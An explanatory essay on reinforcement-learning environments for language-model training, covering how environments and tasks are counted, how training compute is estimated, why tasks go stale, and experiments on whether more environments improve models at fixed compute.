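# Reinforcement-learning environments as a source of AI capability that compute counts miss

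## What a training environment is and how training compute is counted

A reinforcement-learning environment is a setting in which an AI model practises tasks and a program scores its attempts. It may be a code repository, a copy of a shopping website, a spreadsheet program or a collection of puzzles. Developers use the scores to adjust the model so that successful behaviour becomes more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned this way from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and AI companies have since extended the method to office software, web browsing and long programming jobs. Models trained this way often work as agents, carrying out a job over many steps with the help of tools.

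People usually describe the scale of a model's training by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used. But two models trained with the same compute might differ in capability if one practised in more environments, or in more varied or better ones. The 2025 *Workshop on Scaling Environments for Agents* at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, assumed this was so, and listed the structure, fidelity and diversity of environments alongside model size, data and compute as things worth scaling up. This was a research programme that needed evidence, and judging that evidence requires defining what counts as one environment and what a compute count includes.

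A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). After each batch, the developer adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The text exists before training begins, and the model's predictions don't affect which text it is trained on next.

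In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the environment supplies tasks, the model attempts them, and feedback on the attempts shapes the next version of the model, which then attempts more tasks. Barber and Denain's January 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, which draws on input from 18 people in the industry, defines the following terms. The environment is the set of actions open to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, plus the surrounding state that determines what those actions do. A task is one objective within the environment. It consists of a prompt, which tells the model what to achieve, and a grader, which is a program or sometimes a second model that scores the result. A rollout is one complete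 attempt at a task.

### One task from start to finish

The standard example is repairing a program that fails a test. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) documents the whole procedure for an openly published coding agent. Suppose a date-handling library crashes on 29 February. The task consists of a bug report and the library's code from before the fix. A container, an isolated bundle of software with its own file system, holds the code and everything needed to run it.

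The model gets three tools, for running commands, editing files and submitting the finished work. It might list the files, open the date module, run a test to see the crash, change a line and run the test again. After each action, the environment returns whatever a real computer would print, and the model uses the record of all this text to choose its next action. The rollout ends when the model submits or reaches a step limit. Most of Song and colleagues' successful rollouts took between 20 and 60 turns.

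The grader then applies the model's changes to a clean copy of the repository. It runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass, to catch repairs that break something else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

A single score gives little information about which behaviour to encourage, so the training program has the model attempt the same task many times. The rollouts differ because generation involves chance. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to use the results, which is to subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. If 16 of 64 rollouts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing rollout gets a value of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. The weight update makes the tokens in passing rollouts more likely and those in failing rollouts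 less likely, in proportion to these values. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The updated model then moves on to the next batch.

In 2025, the developers of DeepSWE-Preview used this loop alone to train an existing open model on about 4,500 repository tasks, with an all-or-nothing reward. According to the model card, *DeepSWE Preview*, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, rose from 23% to 42% within 200 training steps. By January 2026, the best models scored above 80% on the same benchmark, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

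Another piece of software, the harness, sits between the model and the environment. It gives the model tools and instructions, passes its actions to the environment and manages its memory, for example by having the model summarise its progress when the record grows too long. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both include a harness. Anthropic notes that a test of an agent always tests the harness and the model together. Training also depends on both, since a model that can only search text will work through the same bug quite differently from one with a full code navigator.

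### Counting environments

People define these terms differently, which changes the counts a great deal. Barber and Denain report that a coding environment often contains a single task, because preparing another repository takes little work. A working imitation of Excel takes far more effort to build, so its makers may create hundreds of tasks for it. Someone who says "a thousand environments" could mean a thousand bugs to fix or a thousand simulated applications with several hundred thousand tasks in total.

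Other authors draw the boundary elsewhere. Huang and colleagues count everything outside the agent as environment, including human users and other agents. Prime Intellect, a company that runs infrastructure for this kind of training, includes the harness. Its *verifiers v1* (2026) divides an environment into a set of tasks, a harness and the machine on which the rollout happens. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026), which announces a large open collection, has "365,000+ Environments" in its title, but its text counts about 365,000 tasks in 23 sets.

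Even when everyone agrees on the units, different units can support different conclusions. Song and colleagues list four open collections of Python repair tasks. An image here is the stored template from which a container starts.

| Collection | Tasks | Images | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 14,103 | 114 | 114 |
| SWE-rebench | 6,542 | 6,542 | 1,429 |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,578 | 10 |
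| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 2,438 | 11 |

SWE-smith has the most tasks of the four but the fewest images, because it inserts artificial bugs into working code and so uses one image for more than a hundred tasks. R2E-Gym has forty times as many images, but they are snapshots of only ten projects. SWE-rebench seems the most varied of the four for most purposes, though neither the task count nor the image count shows by how much. Distinguishing the setting from the task, as Barber and Denain do, at least prevents the worst confusions.

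### Counting operations

Compute is defined much more precisely. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and the standard rule for language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a model with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about 2N FLOP. Learning also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about 4N FLOP. Pretraining therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token.

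Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the most widely used public database of training compute, applies the rule this way. Pretraining a model with 17 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 17 billion × 10 trillion, or about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

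Reinforcement learning has two phases to count. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, at 2N. Training on it afterwards costs the usual 6N. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) both use versions of the resulting formula:

FLOP ≈ 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

In a hypothetical training run, the same 17-billion-parameter model is given 10,000 tasks, with 64 rollouts per task and 50,000 tokens per rollout. For simplicity, we assume the model generates each token once and trains on it once.

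- Tokens: 10,000 × 64 × 50,000 = 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>
- Generation: 2 × 1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP
- Training: 6 × 1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP
- Total: about 4.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

The formula depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens, but not on where the tokens came from. The total is 4.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> whether all 10,000 tasks are bugs in one repository or come from a thousand different applications, as long as the rollouts are equally long. The formula also doesn't distinguish repeated tasks from new ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the number of prompts that the model processes over the whole reinforcement-learning stage, so running a hundred tasks a hundred times each counts as the same amount of compute as running 10,000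 different tasks once.

Environments affect compute indirectly, since harder tasks tend to produce longer rollouts. But nobody can infer from total compute what the environments were like. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a training method that drew 90,000 rollouts with one that drew 19,200. The second used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations as the first, because it did more arithmetic per token and its rollouts were longer.

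### Costs outside the formula

The short formula also leaves out some of the computation used in training, enough to matter when comparing two published figures. Better bookkeeping can include this computation, but it can't capture the variety of the tasks.

The first is attention, in which a model compares each token it processes with the ones before it. This work grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their estimate because most of their runs used passages of 1,024 tokens, where it added little. Their fuller expression for the forward pass is 2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (model width), and the second term equals the first when the context length is 12 times the width. For a model of the type they studied with a width of 5,120, that is about 61,000 tokens. At the 50,000 tokens in the example above, attention would add roughly 80% to the compute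 for each forward pass.

Compute estimates also differ in how they treat reading. Much of an agent's rollout is text that the environment prints, such as file contents and error messages, which the model has to process before it can act. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* leaves prompt tokens out of the generation term, while *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) has separate expressions for reading and writing. Whether reading is counted can change which phase appears to use more compute, generation or training. Gill and colleagues trained a model of about 8 billion parameters on a simulated retail help desk and counted every token that it read or wrote during its rollouts. The total was 2.49 billion tokens, compared with 0.108 billion in the training phase. The run used about 4.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, 89% of it in generation, compared with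 a quarter in the worked example.

Discarded rollouts explain part of that difference. The training program dropped every group of rollouts with identical scores, leaving between 8 and 20 of the 20 groups in each batch. This could reduce the training tokens by a factor of 2.5 at most, but the actual gap is a factor of 23. Most of the rest probably comes from the model rereading the growing conversation at every turn. Counting only the tokens that a model trained on misses nearly all of this. Some methods also add compute by running a frozen copy of the model over each rollout to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. According to *sGPO* (2026), this brings the total to about 10N per token, which would raise the worked example to 5.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

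The environments also need computers. Song and colleagues kept roughly 13,000 images on ordinary processors, separate from the chips that ran the model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, points out that the number of live containers rises with the number of simultaneous rollouts. The model's FLOP count leaves out the computation used by the environments and by any second model that takes part. In the help-desk run, for example, GPT-4o mini played the customers, but the total that Gill and colleagues report covers only the model in training.

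Finally, a FLOP figure is a poor guide to how long the hardware was busy. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because generation uses them less efficiently. DeepSWE-Preview took six days to train on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Together AI, which took part in the project. At 5–20% of peak speed, the run used between 1.6 and 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, about the same as the worked example. All of DeepSWE-Preview's tasks came from R2E-Gym, the collection with ten repositories.

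## Why reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new tasks

A collection of tasks becomes less useful as a model trains on it. Early in training, the model fails many of the tasks and learns from each success. Later it solves many of them every time, and further practice on those tasks uses about as much compute as before but doesn't change the model. This follows from how many current training methods turn scores into weight updates.

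### The signal from a group of rollouts

The best-known of these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It starts from the subtraction described in the previous section, and the result for each rollout is called its advantage. For G rollouts of one task with rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of rollout i is

A<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>G</sub>) / G

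GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the result as A<sub>i</sub> / (standard deviation + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This step magnifies rare outcomes. If one rollout in 64 passes, the division raises its advantage from 0.98 to about 7.9, while each failure gets only −0.13.

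The division doesn't help when every rollout in a group receives the same reward, r, because every advantage is then r − r = 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. With a pass-or-fail grader, the model therefore learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures. Graders that give partial credit produce fewer ties.

### How often a group is mixed

The chance of getting such a group depends on the pass rate, p, and the number of rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, all G of them pass with probability p<sup>G</sup> and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. The remaining probability belongs to mixed groups:

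P(mixed) = 1 − p<sup>G</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>

| Pass rate | Mixed groups with 8 rollouts | Mixed groups with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

At a pass rate of 99%, the training program needs about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 rollouts, to get one mixed group. Larger groups help at both ends of the table, but going from 8 rollouts to 64 multiplies the compute per group by eight. Some recipes drop the groups with identical scores, and others keep drawing tasks until they have a full batch of mixed ones. Both still use compute to generate the rollouts they discard.

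People who build and buy tasks have rules of thumb that mostly fit this arithmetic. Several of those who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One founder avoided tasks with a pass rate of zero unless a second person had solved them without seeing the answer, because they might be impossible. Others were happy to mix some in with easier tasks, for example at 5% and 30%, so that the hardest ones become learnable after the model has improved on the rest.

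In the same interviews, people described a rule of retiring tasks at a pass rate of around 70%. The formula doesn't explain this threshold, since 94% of groups of eight still contain both passes and failures at that point. The reason is probably that the model can gain at most another 30 percentage points on such a task, and the same rollouts might achieve more on a harder one. Khatri and colleagues used a looser rule, removing problems once the pass rate reached 90%.

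### How tasks go stale

Most problems in a large public collection may already be useless for training a strong model. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from widely used training sets and ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, eight times on each. Only 12.2% of the problems gave mixed results. The model solved 81.5% every time and failed 6.3% every time, so roughly 88% provided no training signal.

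Eight rollouts is a coarse test, because a problem with a true pass rate of 90% will pass all eight 43% of the time. Some of the 88% would therefore be useful with larger groups of rollouts. But filtering did improve the training results. Training on the whole collection raised the model's average over eight mathematics benchmarks by only 1.1 points, from 61.2, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8 points. In a smaller comparison with the same training recipe, 862 problems with mixed results beat the 6,922-problem sample from which they came.

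Lu and colleagues then made new problems. They had stronger models break hard problems into simpler parts, write variants of those parts and recombine them into problems that needed the same kinds of reasoning. They kept the problems that gpt-oss-120b solved only some of the time. Training on these raised the average score by 8.6 points. Filtering alone produced about two-thirds of that gain, so much of the benefit came from matching the difficulty of the tasks to the model. The new problems also had to differ in substance from the old ones. When Lu and colleagues just asked a strong model for variations on a set of problems, training on the variations gave a score of 63.9, compared with 65.3 for the original problems and 69.2 for the more elaborate method.

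The supply of useful tasks is therefore hard to express as a single number. A developer could have the same tasks as a year ago but far fewer useful ones, because a task's usefulness depends on the model and on how long its answers can be. In one test set, switching to a different model with the same length limit moved 32% of the problems between "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". When Lu and colleagues raised the length limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved fell from 33% to 11%.

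Tasks also lose their training value within a single run. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a run in which another 443 prompts became saturated by step 80, meaning that the model's rollouts all earned the same high reward. The paper's method adds constructed failures to groups in which every rollout passed, which restores the contrast that the advantage formula needs. The model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 22% to 33% over the same 80 steps. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes a related approach, starting the model partway through a failed attempt so that it fails more often and has to learn to recover. Reusing old tasks in these ways can delay the need for new ones but seems less likely to remove it, because the model still sees only the situations that the old tasks contain.

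### The S-shaped curve

If useful tasks run out during training, progress should slow even when compute keeps growing. Khatri and colleagues measured how performance changes with compute in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip. They found that an S-shaped curve fits well:

R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)

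Here R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems after training with compute C, and R<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches (unrelated to the advantage above). C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value they fitted for their best recipe, a model has made half of the gain at C<sub>mid</sub>, 90% at three times C<sub>mid</sub> and 99% at ten times, so further compute adds almost nothing to the pass rate.

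Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and found that the results closely followed the extrapolation. They also tested which choices change the ceiling and which mainly change how fast a model approaches it.

- **Higher ceiling:** a larger model, larger batches, longer permitted answers and a better loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise). Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison.
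- **Mainly faster progress:** the way the program averages the loss over tokens and rollouts, how it scales the advantages, and whether the model keeps generating new rollouts while the weights are being updated.

The paper's summary lists the choice of which problems to repeat among those that mainly affect speed, but in the direct comparison, removing problems with pass rates of 90% or more also raised the ceiling. The effect of each choice also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues started from their best recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings.

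The study didn't test how the ceiling depends on the number of tasks. Khatri and colleagues label their equation "fixed model and training data", and nearly all their runs used one collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held out for testing, so more compute meant more passes through the same problems. They did train one model on mathematics and code together, and the curve fitted both, but they left scaling laws for the amount of training data to future work. The ceiling they measured is therefore specific to one combination of model, recipe and tasks, and we can't determine from their results how much of it was due to the tasks.

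The ceiling can also be hard to detect. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, where the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, and compared them with results up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. After step 200, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a model trained on mathematics and some coding problems levelled off. Both runs made fewer than four passes through their tasks, so it isn't surprising that one had yet to level off. Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, but a ceiling could still appear at higher compute than Meta has tried.

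### What a given gain costs

Even before reinforcement learning reaches any ceiling, each improvement may take a lot of compute. The best-known estimate is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), which compares how much OpenAI's reasoning models improved with more reinforcement-learning compute and with more time to reason when answering. In OpenAI's chart for o1, using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the training line was half as steep, Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning would take 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Companies could make increases that large in 2024 and 2025 because they had started from a very small base, but Ord expected such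 increases to become impractical soon.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) found the framing useful but objected that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. The first objection seems right to me about the ratio, because the ratio rests on a few charts from one company, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart.

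Nobody outside OpenAI knows what tasks its models trained on. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that the move from o1 to o3, which used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute, probably also required many additional environments. If so, the slope in Ord's charts combines the effects of more compute and more tasks, and compute alone would have achieved less. But Redwood Research also thought that a shortage of useful environments was limiting reinforcement learning at the time, in which case the same compute might have achieved more with a better supply. It expected fairly steady gains from each of at least the next two or three tenfold increases in compute, provided the training algorithms were well optimised. Ord's figure is best read as describing OpenAI's models in 2024–25, with whatever tasks they had.

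### Changing the task set

Separating the effect of compute from the effect of tasks requires experiments that vary the tasks. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied them while studying how to divide compute between more rollouts per problem and more training steps. With 6,000 problems, larger groups of rollouts kept helping the model, up to 512 per problem. With 500 problems, the benefit stopped at 256, and 512 made the model overfit, meaning it learned the training problems too specifically and got worse on new ones. A model can learn more from a given set of problems with larger groups, as the formula for mixed groups suggests, but the benefit ends sooner when the set is small.

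There is good evidence that some repetition is harmless. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total number of training examples fixed and changed how many were distinct. Repeating each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 repetitions the model clearly overfitted. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Alibaba's open Qwen models performed about equally well on mathematics with different numbers of training samples. These results come from single-answer problems rather than long jobs in software environments, but they make it hard to argue that every task has to be new.

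The most detailed comparison, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, finds a larger benefit from new tasks. They trained Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and varied the number of distinct tasks separately from the number of rollouts for each pairing of a task with an environment. In each case they fitted a curve of the form

L = K × D<sup>−α</sup> + L<sub>∞</sub>

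where D is the quantity they varied and L is the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks, so lower is better. L<sub>∞</sub> is the level that remains however large D becomes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, α was 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. Doubling the number of tasks therefore removed about 16% of the loss above L<sub>∞</sub>, while doubling the rollouts removed about 7%.

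The difference matters more because the extra tasks needed almost no extra compute. He and colleagues gave every task set the same number of updates and rollouts, and the number of tokens varied by less than 4%. Increasing the rollouts multiplied the tokens by up to 32. When they adjusted for this, the value of α for rollouts fell further, to 0.07–0.08. Repetition may explain the apparent conflict with Tan and colleagues, since the smallest task sets here repeated each task more than 25 times. He and colleagues stand by the order of the exponents but not their exact values, which is sensible given the size of the models. They also found that adding tasks gave almost no gain when there were very few environments.

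A model trained on a fixed set of tasks eventually improves very little with more compute, but new tasks can restart its progress. *ProRL*, an open project from Nvidia, trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual, and *RLVE* (2025) describes one ProRL model as saturated after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems. *Golden Goose* (2026) reports that another 1,100 GPU-hours on the original ProRL tasks brought only marginal improvements to a saturated model. Adding tasks made from ordinary internet text allowed it to improve again, most of all in science, where the original collection had fewer problems.

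## What more environments add when compute is held fixed

New tasks can come from environments a model has already trained in or from new ones. He, Chen and colleagues found that extra tasks gave almost no gain when there were very few environments, so the difference seems to matter. But the effect of new environments is hard to isolate, because adding an environment usually adds tasks too. The clearest attempt is *RLVE* (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments), a November 2025 paper by Zhiyuan Zeng, Hamish Ivison and colleagues that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

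### Environments with unlimited problems

Zeng and colleagues build each environment from three parts. The input template is a text with blanks, such as a request to sort a list of numbers. The problem generator is a program that fills the blanks at random. The verifier grades the model's answer. In the sorting environment, it sorts the list with an ordinary program and compares the result with the answer. An unreadable answer earns −1, and a list of the wrong length earns −0.5. Otherwise the reward is (x/N)<sup>10</sup>, where x is how many of the N numbers are in the right place. Eight out of ten in place earns about 0.11.

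The model has to reason to the answer without running any code, while the environment can run whatever it needs. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. In the integration environment, the generator makes up a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and checks that the result matches that derivative, so neither program has to solve an integral. The Sudoku generator starts with a completed grid and blanks out some cells.

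Every environment also has a difficulty level, d, which starts at 0 and has no upper limit. For sorting, the length of the list grows roughly as 3 × 1.1<sup>d</sup>, from 3 numbers at level 0 to about 20 at level 20. The training program raises the difficulty as the model improves:

1. It tracks the share of correct rollouts at the highest level in use.
2. Once it has enough rollouts at that level (128 in the standard settings), it checks whether at least 90% are correct.
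3. If so, it adds the next level. In either case, it resets the count and starts again.
4. It draws problems only from the top four levels in use, so the easiest ones drop out over time.

With several environments, the program picks one at random for each new problem and tracks each environment's difficulty separately. Problems are still useful at the high threshold of 90%, because by the formula for mixed groups, 81% of groups of 16 rollouts contain both passes and failures at that pass rate.

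Zeng and colleagues tested this rule by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting or multiplication alone. When they fixed the difficulty between levels 0 and 1, the model eventually mastered every problem, so the share of useful problems fell to zero and its scores stopped rising. When they fixed it between 0 and 100, the model always had something left to learn, but most problems were too hard and it learned slowly. The adaptive version avoided both problems. No single fixed range would suit a large collection of environments, because the highest level models reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across 256 environments.

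The full suite, RLVE-Gym, has 400 environments. The team wrote them by hand after finding that language models couldn't yet write them reliably. They include adapted programming-contest problems, mathematical operations, logic puzzles, classical algorithms and NP-complete problems (a class in which solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find).

### From one environment to 256

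To test the effect of the number of environments, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 at random and generated 50 problems from each to make a 2,500-problem test. They then chose 256 of the remaining environments for training and made three smaller sets from these, each contained in the next larger one.

| Environments in the set | What the set adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | Division, sorting and a game based on Euclid's algorithm |
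| 16 | Twelve more, including shortest paths, Hamiltonian paths and logical satisfiability |
| 256 | Another 240 from across the suite |

They trained four models on each set with identical settings. One was a 7-billion-parameter base model, which had only been pretrained. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters. One of these had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1 model, and the other two, DeepScaleR and ProRL, had already had a good deal of reinforcement learning. All four models were more accurate on the held-out environments when trained on a larger set.

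This design varies the number of environments without changing the amount of data. In an ordinary collection, fewer environments usually means fewer problems, so the model repeats them more often and may overfit. Here, the multiplication environment can generate new problems for as long as training lasts. With 128 problems per training step, 400 steps use 51,200 problems, which are all multiplication in the smallest set and are spread across environments in the largest, at about 200 each. The model does better on unfamiliar environments when its training problems come from many environments.

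The experiment is less informative about how much each extra environment is worth. Zeng and colleagues tested only one sequence of sets, which starts with arithmetic, and a different single environment might have done better than multiplication. The largest set also contains close relatives of some test environments. For example, training and testing use different versions of the Skyscraper logic puzzle and the Countdown number game. The model also practises counting minimum spanning trees (the ways to connect all the points in a network with the smallest total link weight) and is tested on finding one. Some of the gain at 256 environments may come from practice on these similar tasks, although none of the test environments appeared in training. According to Zeng and colleagues, an earlier project, InternBootcamp, had also found that more environments helped, but it didn't guarantee that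 its test environments were absent from training.

The idea is older than reasoning models. *RLVE* cites Procgen, a 2020 collection of simple video games by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, as a case in which variety mattered more than the volume of data. A program generates the levels of each game, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. A new level is closer to a new task than to a new environment, because it has the same rules and controls as the old ones and differs from them much less than Sudoku differs from multiplication.

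### Restarting a saturated model

The headline result of *RLVE* comes from a different experiment, which started from the saturated ProRL model described earlier. Zeng and colleagues trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and its average over six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continued training on the old collection had added only 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. The gain per GPU-hour was therefore more than 20 times as large with the new environments. The *RLVE* code repository lists the scores for each benchmark:

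| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 51.9 | 56.5 | 4.6 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 34.0 | 39.8 | 5.9 |
| OMEGA-500 (mathematics) | 24.2 | 27.8 | 3.6 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 2.7 |
| BBEH (logical reasoning) | 7.3 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.9 | 27.5 | 1.6 |

The model improved on all six benchmarks, although the environments were puzzles and exercises that didn't target any of them. This is good evidence that the new training material was better for this model than the old. It is weaker evidence that the number of environments mattered, because the new problems also had different content, came in unlimited supply and got harder as the model improved. In a separate test on the 256 environments, models did better with adaptive difficulty than with levels fixed between 0 and 20, so adaptive difficulty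 helps even when the environments stay the same. Another research team trained the model used for comparison, so the two runs may also have differed in other settings.

The old tasks were also a weak baseline. A model that has stopped improving on them, as in *Golden Goose*, will probably gain more from almost any suitable new material.

Zeng and colleagues avoided that problem in a second comparison, starting from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model with no previous reinforcement learning for reasoning. Using the same settings, they trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. According to the *RLVE* repository, the first copy's average score rose from 35.1 to 40.2 in 400 steps, about two points higher than the second copy's. The two had similar scores on the AIME competitions, but the first did better in programming and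 logical reasoning, where mathematics problems might be expected to help less. This comparison is fairer, but the training sets still differ in subject matter and adaptive difficulty as well as number of environments. Only the experiment with nested sets isolates the effect of number.

### Four kinds of coding problem

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of problems and divided them among more environments. A large model wrote short Python functions, which they used in four environments. In induction, the model being trained sees example inputs and outputs and has to write the function. In deduction, it sees the function and an input and has to predict the output. In abduction, it sees the function and an output and has to find an input that produces it. In fuzzing, it has to find a valid input that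 makes a test of the function fail.

One copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 20,000 induction problems, and another trained on 5,000 problems from each of the four environments. The second copy did significantly better on two mathematics benchmarks, even though all of its training problems were about code. On LiveCodeBench, it solved slightly fewer problems when it had one attempt at each, but more when it needed only one success in ten attempts. The first copy also overfitted to easy problems and got worse on those of medium difficulty, which the second copy avoided.

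The second copy lost a little because LiveCodeBench requires working programs, and induction is the only one of the four environments that also does. It had 75% fewer induction problems, so the loss is surprisingly small. A developer who cared only about single-attempt scores on one benchmark might still prefer the narrower training set, at least with a budget of this size.

Sancaktar and colleagues also compared the synthetic four-environment set with 25,000 real problems from programming contests. The results were similar. Both Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did better in mathematics and solved more problems within ten attempts when trained on the synthetic set, which had 20% fewer problems. This comparison changes the source of the problems as well as the number of environments, so it is weaker evidence for the effect of that number than the comparison with 20,000 induction problems.

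Adding more contest problems didn't help much. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000, Qwen3-8B's progress still levelled off early. Training on the original 25,000 plus 20,000 synthetic induction problems gave better results than the set of 81,000 on most coding measures, with the same total amount of training. The induction problems differ from ordinary contest problems in their templates and in the form of their inputs and outputs, and this modest change of format seems to have helped more than another 56,000 ordinary problems.

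### Hundreds of generated puzzles

Handmade suites are small, so several groups have had language models write the environments. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *ReSyn*, obtained 418 reasoning environments this way and generated about 16,000 problems from them, roughly 38 per environment. When they kept the total number of problems the same, training on more environments led to substantially better results. This agrees with the nested-set experiment, but in a setting where the supply of training problems was finite.

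Their main results are harder to interpret. After 400 training steps on the full set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 65.9 to 75.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. SynLogic, an earlier model of the same size trained on a similar amount of data from far fewer environments, had a reported score of 66.5. But He, Weir and colleagues chose many of their topics by showing a language model one problem from each BIG-Bench Hard task and asking for keywords, so the topics came partly from the test even though the training problems were new. They also found that SynLogic's evaluation had understated the original Qwen model's score because it failed to extract some answers, so SynLogic's own score may be too low as well. The choice of topics is less of a concern for the gain in school mathematics, from 82.3 to 91.4 on the GSM8K benchmark.

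Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCALER* that although one environment can supply endless problems, they all share a small set of patterns and ways to go wrong. A longer list or a larger graph makes a problem harder without making it different, so learning can stall once the model has mastered the patterns. Their training program therefore keeps 64 environments active out of a pool of 2,739, each made from a programming problem. It replaces an environment when the model's difficulty level there stops rising over ten steps. The retired environment returns to the pool, since the model may learn more from it later. Each step uses eight rollouts of one problem from each active environment, or 512 in total, so enlarging the pool doesn't add to the compute count.

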